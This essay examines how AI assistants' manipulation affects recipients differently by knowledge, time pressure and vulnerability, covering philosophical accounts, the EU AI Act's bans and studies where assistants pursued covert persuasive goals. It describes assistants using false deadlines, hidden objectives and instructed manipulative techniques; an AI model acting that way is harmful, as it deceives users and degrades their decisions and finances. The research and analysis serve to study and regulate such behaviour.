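# How the Persuasive Effects of AI Assistants Vary with the Recipient's Knowledge, Time Pressure and Vulnerability

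## What manipulation is, and why the recipient matters

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and gives advice in ordinary language. People consult assistants about money, health, travel and their private lives, and the answers change what they believe and do. Persuasion is any communication that has such an effect, by fair means or not. Researchers who measure it usually report the average change in opinion among the people who read a message, which can hide large differences between them. The same message may inform someone who knows the subject and has a week to think, but mislead someone who knows nothing about it and has ten minutes.

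The recipient is the person an assistant addresses. A recipient is vulnerable when a lasting trait, a passing state or a circumstance makes them easier to influence against their interests, or makes that influence more damaging. Few people doubt that recipients differ in vulnerability, but it is less clear whether the same words can be honest advice to one person and manipulation of another. That depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers have argued for decades without agreeing on a definition.

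They do agree on the neighbouring concepts. Rational persuasion gives people facts and arguments that they can weigh. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from the philosopher Allen Wood. A mugger, for example, relies on the victim to reason well and hand over her purse. Manipulation exploits weaknesses in a person's judgement or situation instead of giving reasons. Deception means causing someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Both Carroll and colleagues' paper and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treat it as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation can also work without falsehoods. A guilt trip may contain no false statements, and Carroll and colleagues point out that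 someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes that really happened.

### Four accounts

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. He explains the idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice at hand. A trick that fails is still a manipulative act, because the attempt is enough.

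In the 1996 version of Noggle's account, the ideals are the sender's own, so a manipulator tries to induce a state that he himself regards as faulty. An adviser who frightens a client because he is frightened too does not manipulate her, even if the fear is groundless. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which a groundless fear is faulty whatever the adviser thinks of it. Anne Barnhill adds that falling short of the ideals must typically be against the recipient's interest. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account "influencer-centered", which fits because the account judges manipulation by the sender's aim. The recipient's situation still matters, since nobody can say whether alarm is appropriate without knowing what the alarmed person faces.

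*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the recipient is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. On this view, awareness gives people back authorship of their decisions, because someone who knows that a seller wants them to buy can take that into account. The sender must also intend the influence to be hidden, but the same message may manipulate one recipient and not another who can see through it.

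Covertness is also the account's weak point. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are usually open, yet most people call them manipulative. A defender can answer that someone who recognises a guilt trip and gives in anyway has acted on a poor reason rather than been manipulated. Noggle instead widened his theory in 2025 into what he calls the Mistake Account, on which pressure manipulates people by getting them to act against their own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that this may not convince everyone. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it backfires in some cases.

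Neither theory applies easily to a machine. In Noggle's theory, the manipulator has opinions about which beliefs are faulty, and it is uncertain whether a language model has opinions in the relevant sense. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation vary, and try to state each one so that someone could measure it in an AI system.

- A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. A model that developers train on users' approval, for example, has an incentive to do whatever wins approval.
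- It has *intent* if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will serve some objective. This makes no claim about consciousness or moral status.
- *Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm* means, on the most recent proposal they review, that the person would have been better off on balance without the action.

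Each dimension has problems. An incentive to manipulate is not sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it, and not strictly necessary, because a system with random settings could manipulate by chance. There is no agreed measure of intent. People may not know how a system decides, how its developers trained it, or even that a system is at work, and Carroll and colleagues cannot say which kind of ignorance should count as covertness. Harm is hard to estimate because people's beliefs and tastes change anyway, so any estimate needs a guess at how they would have changed without the system. Still, the recipient matters in this scheme because covertness and harm depend on what happens between the system and a particular person, while incentive and intent are properties of the system.

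El-Sayed and colleagues define a manipulative output by three features. The system communicates it in a manner likely to shape, reinforce or change the user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (the shortcuts people use in judging) or misrepresents information. And it is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the user's decision-making. The definition does not mention intent. The recipient matters because how likely an output is to degrade someone's decision depends on who is deciding.

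According to a footnote to one of the paper's tables, which goes further than the definition, arguments in a language the audience does not speak, or in technical terms it cannot follow, are not rational persuasion and come closer to manipulation in disguise. So a sound argument can fail to be rational persuasion because of who hears it. The paper also distinguishes process harm, which is damage to a person's autonomy or capacity to decide, from outcome harm, which is any harm that follows. Advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight, even if it persuades both by fair means.

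In an appendix, El-Sayed and colleagues list what makes an audience easier to persuade: youth, some mental health conditions, loneliness, poverty or insecurity, lack of knowledge of the subject, and the timing of the message. These are reasonable hypotheses, but most of the evidence for them comes from psychology, neuroscience and business research on other kinds of message. El-Sayed and colleagues say only that they believe it will hold for text from language models.

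### One sentence, two travellers

Suppose a travel site's assistant tells two users, "Book today. The price rises at midnight." One user has bought flights for twenty years, knows where to look up past fares, and has a week to decide. The other has never bought a ticket and must travel tomorrow. The company earns the same from either sale. The claim may be true or false.

If the deadline is false and the novice reads it, all four accounts give grounds for complaint. Noggle's account applies because the assistant, or the company that wrote its instructions, is trying to make her believe something it takes to be false. Roessler and Susser's applies because she cannot see that the deadline is meant to rush her and has no easy way to find out. El-Sayed and colleagues' second clause explicitly covers misrepresentation. Carroll and colleagues' dimensions apply less evenly. The incentive is there,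 the covertness is high, and intent is plausible if the assistant chose the line because it sells, but there may be no harm. She had to buy a ticket today anyway, and if she would have bought the same seat at the same price, the lie has cost her nothing. It does cost her something if it stops her from looking at a cheaper flight or at the train. There is process harm, in El-Sayed and colleagues' sense, in either case, because someone has tampered with her decision.

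The experienced buyer reads the same false sentence, looks up the fare history, recognises the ploy and closes the window. On Noggle's account, the sentence is still a manipulative act because the attempt is enough. On Roessler and Susser's account, nothing hidden has steered him, so the company has at most engaged in a manipulative practice that failed. Of the four dimensions, only incentive and intent remain. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition leaves open whether "likely to convince" refers to this user or to users in general, which matters here because the sentence is unlikely to convince him but quite likely to convince many others.

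He can still be harmed, though. If he is tired and believes the false deadline, he gives up a week in which the fare might have fallen. The deadline then harms him more than it harmed the novice, who had no week to lose, so an invented deadline can do more harm to someone who isn't short of time.

When the claim is true, the experienced buyer has simply learnt something useful. He knows roughly what a fare rise amounts to and can decide whether to care. The true claim to the novice is the hard case. It gives her a real reason to book before midnight, and an assistant that kept quiet might cost her money; measured against silence, the harm is negative. Yet she cannot tell whether the rise will be £5 or £150, and she may well take the sentence to imply that this is the fare to buy. Here the accounts come apart:

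- for Noggle, everything depends on whether the assistant means to inform her or to narrow her attention to the clock;
- for Roessler and Susser, on whether she can see that the sentence is a selling line as well as a fact;
- for Carroll and colleagues, the sentence may resemble the talk of plane crashes, true in itself and false in what it suggests;
- for El-Sayed and colleagues, on whether a bare deadline is a reason she is equipped to use.

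A longer sentence would help in each of these respects, such as "The fare goes up by £8 at midnight, and two other airlines fly tomorrow." An experienced buyer hardly needs this information, but it could give a novice a reason to weigh instead of just pressure to buy.

Someone who saw only the text could not tell these cases apart, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask an AI model for everyday advice over five to ten turns. Some of the models pursued a hidden aim, harmful or benign. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Shen and colleagues then scored the conversations with four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and found that the scores did not track how far people's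 beliefs had moved. Finding a manipulative technique in a message therefore does not establish how the message affected someone. Differences between recipients may explain the mismatch between scores and belief changes, but the detectors may also be poor, or the topics may have differed in how firmly people held their views.

Shen and colleagues also suggest a different place for the recipient in the theory. They first ask whether an influence is manipulation, mainly by looking at whether it is hidden, exploits weaknesses and is tailored to the individual. They then judge how bad it is by the user's vulnerability, whether the user can reverse the action, and how unequal the two sides are in power. Under this scheme, the false deadline can be manipulation in both cases but worse in the novice's. Separating the two questions has the advantage that the classification does not change with every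 new fact about the user. The separation is not quite complete, because a weakness has to belong to someone, so the first question also depends partly on the recipient.

### What the sender could have known

Any account on which the same message can manipulate one recipient but not another faces an objection about fairness. A user who types "flights to Lisbon tomorrow" might be a travel agent or a first-time flyer on her way to a funeral, and the assistant cannot tell which. If its reply would manipulate only one of them, the assistant (or its maker) seems to be answerable for a fact it had no way of knowing. The objection also applies to any rule meant to protect vulnerable people, including the European Union's ban on AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Defining manipulation by the message alone, or by the sender's aim alone, would avoid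 the objection.

The usual reply is that influence can exploit a weakness in this person whether or not the sender is to blame. Blame can depend on what the sender knew or should have known. For example, a driver who hits a pedestrian has injured her whether or not he could have seen her, but his guilt depends on whether he was looking. Some philosophers include a similar idea in their accounts of manipulation. Marcia Baron, as Carroll and colleagues report, holds that a manipulator need not be aware of any intent to manipulate, and that it is enough to want a result and be reckless about how one gets it. Michael Klenk, whose view Noggle discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats manipulation as a form of negligence, in which the manipulator uses a method without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants.

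Applied to the travel site, the reply implies that the assistant cannot be excused as uninformed if the user has written that this is her first flight and she is terrified of missing it. If she has written nothing, the assistant may be blameless on that occasion while the company is not. A company that shows one sentence to a million people can be certain that many of them are novices, even if it cannot tell which. Carroll and colleagues also insist that attributing intent to a system does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

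The reply is persuasive up to a point, but "should have known" can turn into a duty to find out, and an assistant that asks about, or quietly infers, a user's ignorance and fears collects the information a manipulator would want. El-Sayed and colleagues write that tailoring a rational argument to the person can be part of arguing responsibly, but that tailoring also makes fearmongering work better on someone prone to anxiety. Sometimes the assistant can avoid the problem by giving everybody the fuller sentence, with the size of the rise and the alternatives, without learning who needed it. That will not work where the right advice differs between users, as in the calorie example.

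### Why knowledge and time should matter

So far the novice's disadvantage has been an assumption. Psychology offers two theories that support it, and both complicate it.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out the elaboration likelihood model in the 1980s. Elaboration, their term for careful thought about the content of a message, requires motivation and ability. People lack motivation when the subject doesn't concern them, and ability includes having enough knowledge, time and quiet to judge the arguments. When people have both, they take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, and the strength of the arguments determines how much their views change. When either is missing, they rely more on the peripheral route, responding to cues such as a confident tone, the speaker's apparent expertise or the number of points made. The two routes are the ends of a scale, and most decisions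 fall somewhere along it.

The novice has plenty of motivation but lacks the knowledge and time to judge the message, so the model predicts that she will rely on cues, such as a midnight deadline stated fluently and confidently.

The model predicts that careful thinkers will be more moved than others by a strong argument and less moved by a weak one that is impressively presented, so people who cannot think carefully are not always easier to persuade. If an assistant explains in detail why a fare is a bargain, and it is one, an experienced buyer may be more likely than a novice to book it. People who know a subject are also better at finding objections to what they would rather not believe. If a study finds that experts change their minds less than novices but does not vary the quality of the arguments, its results cannot show whether the experts were discerning or stubborn. Critics complain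 that the model allows one characteristic to play so many roles that almost any result can be made to fit, which is a reason to state the expected direction of an effect before collecting the data.

The marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published the persuasion knowledge model in 1994. They distinguished knowledge of the topic, knowledge of the persuader and knowledge of persuasion itself, which is what people have learnt about the tactics others use on them and how to cope with those tactics. They mainly observed that a tactic changes its meaning once the recipient recognises it as a tactic. For example, a buyer who recognises a countdown clock beside a fare as a sales tactic treats it as evidence about the seller rather than information about the fare.

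Someone may know a subject but not recognise a manipulative tactic, or the reverse. A retired car salesman who has never flown may immediately spot urgency framing (wording that tells a person to act quickly, whether or not time is short) but not know whether the fare will rise. An engineer who understands airline pricing software may feel hurried without noticing why. A researcher who measures "expertise" with a quiz on air fares has measured only knowledge of the subject. Time pressure may affect both abilities, since noticing a tactic and checking a fact both take some attention, but this is an inference from the theories and needs its own evidence.

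A recent experiment suggests that recognizing manipulation can make it much less effective. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden objective. For some participants, an interface flagged the agent's manipulative tactics during the conversation, explained how each might work on them, and named the hidden incentive it might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the agent's objective than those of participants without the interface, although the flags did not teach them about the topic under discussion. In interviews before the experiment, one participant came close to defining a lack of persuasion knowledge when describing "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

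The result is an imperfect test of Friestad and Wright's account. The interface exposed the agent's motives as well as its tactics, so it also added to people's knowledge of the persuader, and participants came to see the agent as less ethical and less reliable. Some of the effect may be plain distrust, which would also make people resist good advice. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which disclosure failed to help because people recognised the manipulation and carried on as before.

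### Moderators and interaction effects

Researchers use the concepts of moderators and interaction effects to test whether knowledge or time makes a difference. A moderator is a characteristic of the person or situation that makes an effect larger or smaller. An interaction effect is the difference between the effect in one group and the effect in another. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a travel site randomly shows half of its users plain wording ("this fare is available") and half urgency framing ("book today, the price rises at midnight"), then counts how many book the same day.

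| Group | Plain wording | Urgency framing | Effect of urgency framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced buyers | 30% | 34% | +4 pp |
| Novices | 40% | 58% | +18 pp |

A percentage point, or pp, is the unit for the difference between two percentages. The urgency framing adds 4 points among experienced buyers and 18 among novices, so the interaction effect is 18 − 4 = 14 points, and experience is the moderator. The interaction effect does not include the 10-point gap in the first column, because novices book sooner even when nobody hurries them. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect is 11 points, which is too high for experienced buyers and too low for novices.

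If most of the experienced buyers in this imaginary study had a week to spare and most of the novices had to leave tomorrow, as in the example of the two travellers, the 14 points could be due to knowledge, time or both. To separate the two effects, the study would also need experienced buyers in a hurry and novices with time to spare.

The table also doesn't show whether anyone was manipulated, because that depends on whether the price really did rise at midnight. If it did, the novices may have moved further because the sentence told them something the others already knew, and the 18 points would partly measure how much they learnt. If the price stayed the same, the 18 points would measure how many people rushed into buying because of a false claim.

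## The European Union's ban on exploiting vulnerable people

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains two bans that deal with influence. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits harmful manipulation, which it identifies mainly by the technique an AI system uses. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, which it identifies mainly by who the recipient is. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks either risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

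The Act does not define most of its important terms. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the Commission understands them. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are meant to help national authorities enforce it.

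### The elements of the two bans

An authority has to establish every element of a ban. It also has to establish a plausible causal link from the technique or exploitation to the person's behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm.

| Element | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, Article 5(1)(b) | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | The same | The company |
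| Means | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | The system in (a); the system and the recipient in (b) |
| Distorted behaviour | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially | The system for the aim; the recipient for the effect |
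| Harm | Significant harm to someone, actual or reasonably likely | The same | The recipient, or other people |

The European Commission understands subliminal techniques as those that influence people without their noticing, such as an image that flashes by too fast to register. Purposefully manipulative techniques influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or their situation. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. No person has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". A model may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, and the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues' paper on this point. The technique also does not have to be hidden. The Act's preamble extends the ban to people who notice the influence but cannot resist it, so the ban is wider than Roessler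 and Susser's account, which requires the influence to be hidden.

The recipient matters more when an authority assesses whether a system distorts behaviour. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires an understanding of the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. Authorities should normally ask whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average individual in the group that the system targets. For example, the average visitor to a travel site may see through a false midnight deadline, but if the site targets first-time flyers, the test applies to the average first-time flyer, who may not. If a system tailors its influence so closely to individuals that an average is of little use, the authority may instead examine the effect on a particular person.

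Article 5(1)(b) does not require proof that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The Commission says this is because the vulnerabilities of children and the other protected groups already reduce that ability. Membership of a group therefore partly replaces the evidence about the individual used under Article 5(1)(a). Membership alone is not enough, though. The system must still exploit a weakness that the person has because of their age, disability or situation, which a shrewd retired banker of eighty may not have.

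Both bans apply only if the harm is significant. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. They should also consider how vulnerable the affected people are, so a harm that most adults could tolerate may be significant for a child. Under Article 5(1)(b), the recipient's vulnerability can therefore matter both in deciding whether the ban covers them and in judging how serious the harm is.

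The guidelines also partly address the objection that a company cannot know who is reading. They direct authorities to consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable precautions. In one example, a well-being chatbot encourages people to exercise without rest or water. Its maker is responsible if it could expect some users to follow the advice and come to serious harm, even if it meant well and could not identify those users in advance. The maker is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in his private life that it knew nothing about.

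### Who counts as vulnerable

The European Commission reads the word "vulnerabilities" broadly, to include cognitive, emotional, physical and other kinds of susceptibility. But the phrase "due to" in Article 5(1)(b) narrows the ban to susceptibility that results from belonging to one of the three groups.

Age covers everyone under 18 as well as older people, who may have reduced cognitive capacity or struggle with the technology. Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with other barriers, hinders someone from taking part in society on equal terms. The "specific social or economic situation" is the most flexible of the three categories. The preamble to the Act gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples. The Commission adds that the category mainly covers stable characteristics, but that temporary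 unemployment, over-indebtedness or migration status may also qualify.

The Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness because anybody may experience it, so it is not specific to a social or economic position. They mention "grievances" alongside loneliness but not grief. The same reasoning would exclude grief, since people in any social or economic position can be bereaved. A long-term depressive illness might qualify as a disability, so a bereaved person's protection could depend on how long their distress lasts and whether it amounts to an impairment.

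Lack of expertise is not a ground for protection either. The guidelines note that disadvantaged people often have lower digital literacy, but treat this as a consequence of the disadvantage. The ban therefore does not protect a wealthy surgeon just because they know nothing about bonds. A pressing deadline also does not place anyone in a protected group, though it could matter under Article 5(1)(a), because manipulative techniques may exploit "situational factors". The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include altering a user's perception of time to make them impatient.

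The list leaves some boundaries unclear. The Commission notes that the isolation many older people experience can amplify manipulation, so loneliness may count when it comes with old age. Companies can also target a protected group indirectly. The guidelines treat advertising predatory financial products to people in poor postcodes as exploitation, but not targeting people by the make of their phone or how often they travel, even though these can also indicate income. A system that disadvantages poor people by accident, through biased data, does not automatically exploit them. But the Commission would treat it as exploitation if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause them significant harm, and does nothing to correct it.

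### What the Commission treats as lawful persuasion

The guidelines describe persuasion as open influence. A persuasive system may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it gives people relevant and accurate information, explains its purpose and how it works, and helps them judge for themselves. Manipulation usually relies on hidden methods and benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. For example, a company manipulates customers if it secretly reads their emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy, but not if it analyses their emotions with their knowledge to give them better support. Consent can also matter. The European Commission would allow a language course to use subliminal techniques if learners know about them and freely agree.

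Few advertisements meet this description of persuasion, since few explain the seller's objectives, but that does not make them illegal. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The bans apply only where every element is present. The Act therefore does not prohibit a good deal of influence that falls short of the Commission's ideal of persuasion. For example, an assistant can be manipulative in the ordinary sense but remain outside Article 5 because the likely harm is small.

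### Three sales

Suppose a man tells a lender's assistant that he owes money on four credit cards and cannot pay this month's rent. The assistant replies that a new loan would "take the worry away" and offers him one at 40% interest. His debts may count as a specific economic situation, which the assistant has used to sell him the loan. If he would not otherwise have borrowed, and the interest is likely to ruin him, all the elements of Article 5(1)(b) are plausibly present. Nobody has to show that he misunderstood the loan. But if the assistant had offered a cheaper loan that replaced the four debts and lowered his payments, it would have used the same information to give him good advice. The Act does not stop banks from considering a customer's situation lawfully and for the customer's benefit.

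The second user is a lonely man of thirty-five who talks to a companion app every evening. When his free trial ends, the app tells him that it will miss him and asks for £15 a month. Article 5(1)(b) does not apply, because loneliness is not a protected ground. Article 5(1)(a) might apply, since the message works on a psychological weakness, but £15 a month that he can stop paying at any time is hardly significant harm. The assessment would be different if the app made him so dependent that his mental health suffered, a harm the guidelines discuss. If he were fifteen, or eighty and isolated by age, Article 5(1)(b) could apply to the same message, but the harm would still have to be significant.

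The third is a woman who has inherited £200,000 and has never invested. An assistant tells her that a fund closes to new investors at six o'clock, and she puts in half the money. She is wealthy and healthy and has no obvious disadvantage, so the exploitation ban does not cover her, and the case depends on Article 5(1)(a). If the deadline is false, the technique is deceptive. The deadline also leaves her no time to learn about the risks, which directly affects whether her decision was informed. ThePrint reported when the guidelines came out that the prohibited practices include AI-enabled "dark patterns" (designs that steer users into choices) meant to manipulate people into substantial financial commitments, and half her inheritance is a substantial commitment.

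If the fund really closes at six, her case is much harder to prove. The guidelines draw on consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. But an authority would still need to show that the assistant did more than pass on a useful fact, and that serious loss was reasonably likely. A sound investment made in a hurry is not a significant harm, even if she understood little of it. The Act therefore protects her less readily than the indebted borrower, although she may have understood her decision less than he understood his.

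### The average consumer and the vulnerable one

The older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 protects some of the people whom Article 5(1)(b) leaves out. It governs how businesses treat consumers throughout the Union, whether or not the businesses use AI. Courts usually judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, allowing for social, cultural and linguistic factors. The average consumer is a legal construct, not a statistical average, so a court does not need to find that a certain percentage of shoppers were misled.

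The directive makes an exception for groups that are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of such a group, and the trader could reasonably foresee this, courts judge it from the viewpoint of the group's average member. The list omits poverty. "Credulity" has no equivalent in the AI Act and comes closer to describing a novice's difficulty, although someone can know little about funds without being credulous.

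Other rules in the directive depend on the situation rather than on membership of a group. A trader exerts undue influence by exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. When deciding whether a practice is aggressive because of undue influence, courts must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A funeral company that pressures a new widow into buying an expensive coffin would probably qualify. The directive also bans traders outright from falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very limited time to get an immediate decision. A fund manager who invents a six o'clock deadline to rush a customer breaks that rule whether the customer is a novice or a banker.

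The European Commission points out that the directive does not require significant harm, so it could also apply to the £15 subscription. But it covers only dealings between traders and consumers, while Article 5 of the AI Act can also apply to an assistant that sells nothing and urges its user towards violence or self-harm.

### Compass Banca

It is odd for the law to assume that consumers have no cognitive biases if nearly everyone has them. In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), which the Court of Justice decided on 14 November 2024, an Italian court asked whether the law should define the average consumer as more than *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of textbook economics.

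Compass Banca offered customers a personal loan and unrelated insurance at the same time. The Italian competition authority thought customers would wrongly believe they had to buy the insurance to get the loan. It called this effect "framing" and wanted the bank to leave seven days between the signing of the two contracts. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a post on a blog about European consumer law, notes that "framing" normally means a type of cognitive bias, but the Court used it to mean the sales practice itself.

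The Court kept the reasonably well-informed consumer as its standard but accepted that biases may impair even this consumer's decisions. According to the case summary in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), the mere risk that a practice triggers a bias does not mean that the practice materially distorts behaviour. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, stress that someone must "duly establish" the distortion in the particular circumstances. So offering the loan and the insurance together was not always unfair. Once an authority has found such a practice unfair, however, it may require that consumers get a reasonable period for reflection.

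Hinrichs and De Hert call the judgment a cautious update. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, partly approves of it and thinks it allows courts to change how they construct the average consumer. The judgment matters for AI because the Commission cites it and uses consumer law as a guide to "material distortion" in Article 5. An authority could now argue that an assistant's urgency framing impairs the judgement of ordinary people, without showing that its victims were unusually weak. But the authority would need evidence that the wording distorts decisions or is likely to, and a textbook list of psychological biases would not be enough.

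### A fixed list or a universal condition

Some scholars think the law starts from the wrong idea of vulnerability. In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022), Natali Helberger, Marijn Sax and colleagues argue that in digital markets vulnerability is the normal condition of consumers, not a defect of certain groups. A company that controls the interface and records what each person does can learn when that person is tired, anxious or short of money, and adjust its offer accordingly. It can even create the weakness it exploits. On this view, vulnerability arises from the relationship between the person and the system, so anyone may be vulnerable at some time. Hinrichs and De Hert report a similar criticism of the "average consumer" concept, which is that it often overlooks the imbalance of power built into digital services.

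The theory describes AI assistants well. The lonely subscriber and the hurried investor belong to no protected group, but each has told the assistant, or let it infer, what would persuade them. That information is a better guide than age or income to what will work at a given moment.

The theory is harder to turn into a criminal or regulatory offence. If everybody is potentially vulnerable, a ban on exploiting vulnerability becomes a ban on manipulation in general, which the Union already has in Article 5(1)(a). A company can check whether its system targets pensioners or people in debt before selling it, but it cannot list in advance every state a user might be in. A duty to detect those states would also make the company collect the information a manipulator wants. The European Commission also argues that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most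 with the freedoms of others and lead to the Act's highest fines.

Legal certainty is a good argument for some limit, but not necessarily for this list. The social and economic category is already open-ended, so it does not give companies full certainty. The 2005 directive also protects people in a passing crisis without making traders guess, because its rule on misfortune applies only to traders who know of the misfortune. An equivalent rule for AI could cover a user who has just told the assistant that her husband has died. It would do less for someone whose distress the system infers but nobody at the company sees, unless the law treated the system's inference as the company's knowledge.

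### The Code of Practice, enforcement and amendments

The Union also addresses manipulation in general-purpose models, before anyone builds a particular product with them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps makers of these models comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models and lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that their makers must assess. It describes the risk as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It draws attention to long conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

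The code thus focuses on different recipients than Article 5(1)(b) does. It mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, but it mainly concerns electorates and powerful officials rather than individuals such as a lonely subscriber. A developer could test whether its model persuades the average voter and still learn little about whom the model affects most.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, lists two new prohibitions in Article 5, which take effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate material depicting child sexual abuse. Neither adds loneliness,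 inexperience or urgency to the grounds in Article 5(1)(b).

Authorities have had the power to enforce the original bans since 2 August 2025. A year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no regulator had announced any action under them. At that point, the Commission's view that debt may count as a vulnerability but loneliness does not was still untested.

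## Advisers told to manipulate: experiments in finance, health, policy and personal problems

To enforce either ban, an authority would need evidence that an AI system distorts people's decisions. Researchers can produce such evidence by telling an assistant to steer people towards a choice, then measuring what those people believe and do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such studies from Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro advised the participants on public policy, investments or food supplements.

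### What the studies count as manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They build on El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, which left out intent, but bring intent back with the word "deliberately". On their view, all manipulation does process harm, even when no outcome harm follows, so the word "harmful" in their title does not refer to a worse kind of manipulation.

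The researchers use propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, as a proxy for process harm, and efficacy, which is how far the model's influence changes people, as a proxy for outcome harm. Neither measure matches the definition exactly. Counting techniques does not establish that the model used them deliberately, and efficacy includes changes of mind produced by good arguments. The researchers also could not ethically cause the significant harm that manipulation must involve to fall under the European bans. An investor whom the assistant persuades to choose the safer of two funds therefore counts towards its efficacy as much as one whom it persuades to choose the riskier fund.

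### Chatbots against one-sided cards

Participants began by rating their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned about a third of them at random to each of three conditions:

- *No AI.* People read six cards that favoured one side.
- *AI with a goal.* The assistant had the covert goal of winning people over to one side, but the researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
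- *AI told to manipulate.* The assistant had a covert goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative techniques.

Conversations with the assistant lasted at least five exchanges. The cards were as one-sided as the assistant. For example, someone being steered towards the risky fund read three arguments for it and three against the safe one. The comparison therefore shows how much more a conversation persuades people than one-sided reading does, not its total effect.

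Afterwards, participants rated their view again. Those who had initially disagreed counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who had started neutral or in agreement counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The researchers also asked participants whether they would act, by signing a petition or seeing a financial or health adviser, and whether they would put some of their bonus towards a donation, an investment or a trial of a supplement. Participants learnt at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

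These percentages come from the counts in the paper's appendix:

| Outcome | Domain | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Strengthened their view | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Put up money | Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
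| | Policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

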